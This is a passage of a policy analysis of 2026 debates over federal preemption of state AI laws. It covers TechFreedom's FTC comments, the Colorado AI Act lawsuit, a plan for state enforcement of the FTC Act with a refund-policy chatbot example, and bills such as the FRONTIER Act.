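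TechFreedom commented but did not address preemption. Szóka, Jung and Santana Boulton, a legal fellow, argued that the First Amendment bars the FTC from judging whether a chatbot is biased. They pointed out that encyclopedias have long promised accuracy and impartiality, and that the FTC declined in 2004 to investigate Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced". To judge whether such a promise was false, the agency would have to decide what a balanced account of the subject is. They also objected to the disclosure option because it would compel companies to admit bias.

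TechFreedom also disputed the FTC's evidence about consumers. The draft relies on a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, in which 8.7% of users checked facts that mattered in their conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The FTC inferred that the rest trust the system to pursue their objectives, but TechFreedom replied that those users might just be busy or lazy.

The encyclopedia comparison fits a chatbot's account of history well, but it fits hiring software less well because an employer can check whether high-scoring applicants turn out to be good employees. TechFreedom accepts in its filing that the FTC can police claims that evidence can disprove, so its argument does not apply to much of the Colorado example.

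Bilal Sayyed, TechFreedom's senior competition counsel, filed separately and was more supportive of the project. In TechFreedom's announcement of the two filings, he called the aim of telling consumers about hidden objectives "sound". He thought the FTC could fix the draft by following its 1983 policy on deception, which requires better evidence of what consumers were told and what they expected.

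NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include xAI, supported the president's goal and wanted the FTC to finish the statement with changes. Like Jung, it said that nonbinding guidance cannot preempt state law. It warned that the FTC could investigate companies for conduct that a state requires, while the state could still punish them if they stopped. It therefore asked for a safe harbor for companies that comply with state law in good faith, and another for safety measures such as refusing to help with crimes. It also wanted the FTC to send Congress a report on conflicting state laws and recommend an express preemption clause.

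The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, wanted the FTC to withdraw the statement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF agreed with TechFreedom about the First Amendment, and *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) cites a paper by Barthold. The groups noted that the FTC had identified no state law that requires deception. But they did not ask Congress to replace the state laws, and they were more open to regulation than TechFreedom. They suggested that governments might lawfully require developers to publish factual information, such as the standing instructions that steer a chatbot.

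### The Colorado lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued in federal court to block Colorado's original AI Act. The act's rules on algorithmic discrimination exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past injustice. In a passage that NetChoice quotes, xAI argued that the state was therefore banning only the discrimination it disagreed with.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. According to Jung, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. The state replaced the act in May.

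Jung counts this as the task force's first win. The administration got what it wanted, since the act never took effect. But the state had agreed to the pause before the court acted, and Jung mentions no ruling that the act was unconstitutional. The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, though Colorado's governor had been complaining about the patchwork of state laws since before the moratorium failed. Other states can't tell from this case whether their own laws would survive a court challenge.

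It was not a victory for preemption either. NetChoice pointed out that the Justice Department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments and did not argue that federal law preempted Colorado's act. This was the one case where the administration could have tested in court the theory it had ordered the FTC to explain, but it chose other arguments. A win on First Amendment grounds would also have been a problem for supporters of a national standard, because Congress could not have enacted the same rule without violating that amendment.

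Jung doubted that lawsuits alone would be enough to override state AI laws. Each suit can challenge only one law, and the plaintiff has to prove that the law is unconstitutional, which is likely to take a long time. In Colorado the department could join a case that xAI had already brought, but Jung expected it to have more trouble with cases of its own. He didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the free speech rights in question belong to the companies, not the federal government.

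The order's other main legal theory, that states are unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, is also difficult to defend. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. That makes it hard to challenge California's AI laws solely on the ground that developers in other states have to follow them. The argument against Colorado's discrimination rules wouldn't help much either, since a duty to report safety incidents doesn't require developers to favor anyone.

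## What should replace state laws: TechFreedom's plan and the 2026 bills

If agencies and courts can override few state AI laws, it is up to Congress to override others and decide what should replace them. In September 2025, three months before the president's order, Szóka, Sayyed and Jung of TechFreedom offered a partial answer in comments to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council. They proposed that Congress bar states from applying their own consumer protection acts to AI services. State attorneys general would instead enforce Section 5, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, in federal court.

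### Why TechFreedom singled out consumer protection

Under Section 230, a 1996 law, websites are generally not liable for what their users post. That has kept consumer protection law from applying to much of what appears on social networks. But Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helps create the content, and a chatbot writes its own answers. TechFreedom concluded that generative AI companies lack this protection, so differences between state laws that hardly mattered for social networks could matter a great deal for chatbots.

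The state acts, which lawyers call "Baby FTC Acts", don't all follow the federal one. By Jung and his colleagues' count, which is based on a 2019 survey, thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to interpret the state act in line with federal rulings on Section 5. Courts in only five of the remaining twenty states have held that the federal rulings are persuasive. In the other fifteen, "deceptive" could most easily come to mean something different from what it means under federal law.

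A 2011 law review article by Henry Butler and Joshua Wright describes the other differences. Only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act, while consumers can also sue under every state act. At least a dozen states limit plaintiffs to their actual losses or a court order, but most allow more, such as triple or punitive damages. Nearly all let courts award attorney's fees, and most don't require consumers to prove they relied on a false statement.

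These sources predate chatbots like ChatGPT, and TechFreedom gave no example of two states' courts reaching opposite results about the same AI product. Most states already follow federal law on the meaning of deception. State and federal law differ more on private suits and damages, even in the thirty states tied to federal law. The plan would therefore change who can sue, and for how much, more than what counts as deception.

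TechFreedom also overstated the difference on reliance. It said the FTC requires "reasonable reliance", but under the agency's 1983 policy, the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC can prove that without showing that any particular customer relied on the statement.

TechFreedom asked for less on competition law, where state bans on unfair competition can also diverge from federal law. It asked the administration only to urge courts and legislatures to follow federal rulings. Congress could take a similar approach to AI by requiring states to follow Section 5 case law while letting them keep their own remedies. That would fix the problem in the fifteen states without ending private suits.

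### The terms of the plan

Congress has used parts of this approach before. Its laws on children's privacy, spam and online shopping treat violations as violations of Section 5 and let states enforce them. For the details, TechFreedom turned to the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act, a 2015 draft from the Obama administration that never became law. It adapted these terms:

- Individuals could not sue. A state attorney general could, if a practice harmed "a substantial number" of the state's residents.
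- A state suing on its own could win only an order to stop the practice. TechFreedom thought this was generally right, and it opposed civil penalties for novel AI practices because the FTC itself usually can't fine a company for a first violation unless a specific rule prohibits the conduct.
- The state would have to send the FTC its complaint and evidence at least 30 days before suing. The FTC could join the case, take it over or leave it to the state. In an emergency, the state could ask for a faster review.
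- Courts would give "substantial weight" to the FTC's interpretation of the law. TechFreedom considered this the essential provision for keeping the law consistent.
- The FTC could not require companies to use a particular technology.

TechFreedom left the question of refunds to Congress. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek an injunction doesn't let it recover consumers' money. If Congress wanted states to win refunds for consumers, it would have to say so in the law. TechFreedom saw good reason to compensate consumers, but asked only that AI cases follow the same rule as all others.

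The 2015 draft left investigations to the states. TechFreedom's plan departs from it here because the group worried that states would use investigations to pressure AI companies into changing their models' output. It wanted the FTC to be able to intervene and, ideally, companies to have an easier way to raise First Amendment objections in federal court.

TechFreedom's plan departs more sharply from the 2015 draft on preemption. The draft would have overridden state rules on personal data, but it expressly preserved each state's general consumer protection law, which made preemption easier for states to accept. TechFreedom would override that general law for AI, even though it offered the draft as a model for a bipartisan bill.

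### A chatbot that misstates a refund policy

Suppose a national shoe retailer's chatbot tells customers they have 60 days to return a purchase, when the store's policy is 14. A customer who believed the chatbot tries to return a $150 pair of boots after a month, and the store refuses. The state act in this example is not tied to Section 5 and has the features that most state acts share.

| | FTC Act | Untied state act | TechFreedom's plan |
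|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The FTC | The customer or the state attorney general | The FTC, or the state attorney general in federal court |
| What they must prove | The answer mattered to customers and was likely to mislead a reasonable one | The answer was deceptive under the state's own case law; the customer need not prove reliance | The same as under the FTC Act; a state must also show harm to a substantial number of residents |
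| What they can win | An order to stop; usually no fine for a first violation; refunds only through a slower procedure | The $150, possibly tripled, plus attorney's fees; civil penalties in several states | An order to stop; refunds for a state's residents only if Congress allows them |

Under the state act, the customer could win $450 if the state allows triple damages, and a lawyer might take the case because the store could have to pay the legal fees. Under the plan, the attorney general would act only if enough other people complained. The state would then have to wait out the FTC's 30 days, and the customer might get no money even if the state won.

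TechFreedom accepts this because it thinks the costs of private suits against nationwide services considerably outweigh their benefits. It argued that private suits make sense for small disputes, such as a dry cleaner overbilling a customer, because attorneys general can't police every shop, while the FTC deals with larger companies. Suits over a chatbot can be costly. If the chatbot gave 100,000 customers the same wrong answer and each lost $150, triple damages would come to $45 million for what might have been an honest mistake.

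But the $150 dispute is as small as the dry cleaner's, and no attorney general is likely to sue over it alone. TechFreedom suggested limiting preemption to AI services that operate nationwide or have more than a certain number of users. It's unclear whether that would include a dry cleaner's chatbot that runs on a national company's model, because the plan doesn't specify which business's size counts.

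### Would the plan be enough?

TechFreedom's plan addresses the complaint that nothing would replace preempted state laws, at least for deception. It has no equivalent of the safety frameworks and incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require. It is unclear whether the plan would remove those requirements, because TechFreedom described the scope of preemption in two different ways. In one passage it asked Congress to preempt states' "own, potentially divergent consumer protection laws", and in another "the application of state laws to AI services".

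The first wording would leave the frontier-model laws in place, along with much of the patchwork that TechFreedom complains about. The second would remove those laws and might even stop the boot buyer from suing for breach of contract. TechFreedom presented the plan as a simple step Congress could take now, regardless of what other AI legislation it passed later. But under the second wording, the state safety rules could disappear before Congress had written any of its own.

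The plan also relies heavily on the FTC, although Dunstan, Szóka and Jung themselves complained in their October 2025 comments that companies had settled all of its consumer protection cases involving AI. The deception cases they described mostly concern advertising. For example, the FTC accused the legal-services company DoNotPay of falsely claiming that its "robot lawyer" worked like a human one. A retailer can't learn much from that about its liability for a chatbot's answers, although the general test for deception is easy enough to apply to the boots.

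The FTC's 2024 unfairness case against Rytr, an AI writing service, is a better warning about basing a national standard on the FTC's view. The agency charged that Rytr's review generator had almost no legitimate use because customers could produce unlimited fake reviews with it. Two commissioners dissented, including Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. Such a standard could change when the commission's membership does.

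Ferguson's FTC has since proposed treating hidden ideological bias in AI as deception, which TechFreedom considers unconstitutional. TechFreedom's own plan would require courts hearing state cases to give substantial weight to the FTC's reading of Section 5. The First Amendment would still override that reading, but a company might have to fight a state in court to establish that it does.

State suits could eventually let judges rule on these questions. But Jung and his colleagues expected companies to settle quickly even when a suit lacked merit. If so, state suits would produce more settlements but few rulings. The 30-day notice rule also lets the FTC take over a strong state case, which it could then settle cheaply. Giving one agency that power is part of how the rule makes the law more consistent.

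### The regulatory sandbox

In the October comments, TechFreedom also proposed a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products for a limited time without following all the usual rules. Regulators collect data from the tests, and legislators can use it to decide which rules to change. Fourteen states had sandboxes for various industries, and Utah had one for AI.

Jung and his colleagues endorsed Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a September 2025 bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers of federal rules. Applicants would have to explain why the benefits outweighed the risks, including the risk of unfair or deceptive practices. Companies that received waivers would report how many consumers used their products and what risks the products posed. The White House science office would report to Congress each year on the program's benefits and harms.

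A medical AI company might use such a waiver to try a product before Congress or an agency changed the rules for everyone. But the bill would waive only federal rules. A company that screens tenants in Colorado would still have to follow Colorado's law, so the sandbox would do little about the patchwork of state laws.

### What others proposed in 2026

On January 28, 2026, 43 groups asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain AI-specific state laws, in a letter published as Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). NetChoice, CCIA and Thierer of the R Street Institute signed it, but TechFreedom did not. The letter resembles the moratorium more than TechFreedom's plan because the signers asked Congress to block state rules first and write a national framework later. The signers also promised that existing laws would continue to apply.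 TechFreedom's plan would stop states from applying some of those laws to AI, but that may not be why TechFreedom didn't sign.

Jung compared the four main federal proposals in June. He gave a time limit for only one of them, the Great American AI Act.

The White House framework, released in March, called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but left Congress to write the statutes. The Commerce Department's overdue list of "onerous" state laws might have shown which burdens the administration considered undue.

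Blackburn, who had ended the moratorium's chances by abandoning her deal with Cruz, released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same month. It would preempt conflicting state laws and replace them with its own provisions. That fits her 2025 demand for federal protections before preemption. The bill would presumably spare state laws on subjects it doesn't cover.

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Cantwell offered the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argued that this would let federal agencies occupy the field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because a court would have trouble finding field preemption based on voluntary practices.

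On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would have preempted state rules "specifically targeting" AI model development for three years after enactment. States could have kept enforcing their generally applicable laws and their rules on how people sell, deploy or use AI. The draft offered federal requirements for frontier AI in place of the preempted state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

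The draft would have preempted nearly the opposite set of state laws from TechFreedom's plan. It would probably have overridden California's safety rules for frontier developers, while Colorado's rules on automated decisions would have survived and the boot buyer could still have sued. This approach better fits the complaint that one state's law binds everyone, because that complaint applies mostly to model developers.

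The concessions did not win over the opponents. A safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favor. Jung concluded that Congress was gridlocked and that a patchwork of state laws "seems inevitable".

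### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to a congressional press release on Capitol Releases. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting feedback and narrowed the preemption. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

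The bill's requirements vary with the developer's size, and its sponsors want them to serve as uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The requirements address mostly the same subjects as the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the bill offers a substitute for state laws, which both the moratorium and TechFreedom's September plan lacked.

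Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so workers there could be worse off if the federal law replaced all of it.

Congress had not passed a national standard by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

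*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says Democrats will control both chambers after the midterms. It predicts that the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects members to want heavier regulation. The president favors light regulation and could veto any bill, but Londono sees room for a compromise. The FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties. TechFreedom's plan would probably be harder to pass, because it asks Democrats to give up both private lawsuits and state consumer law.
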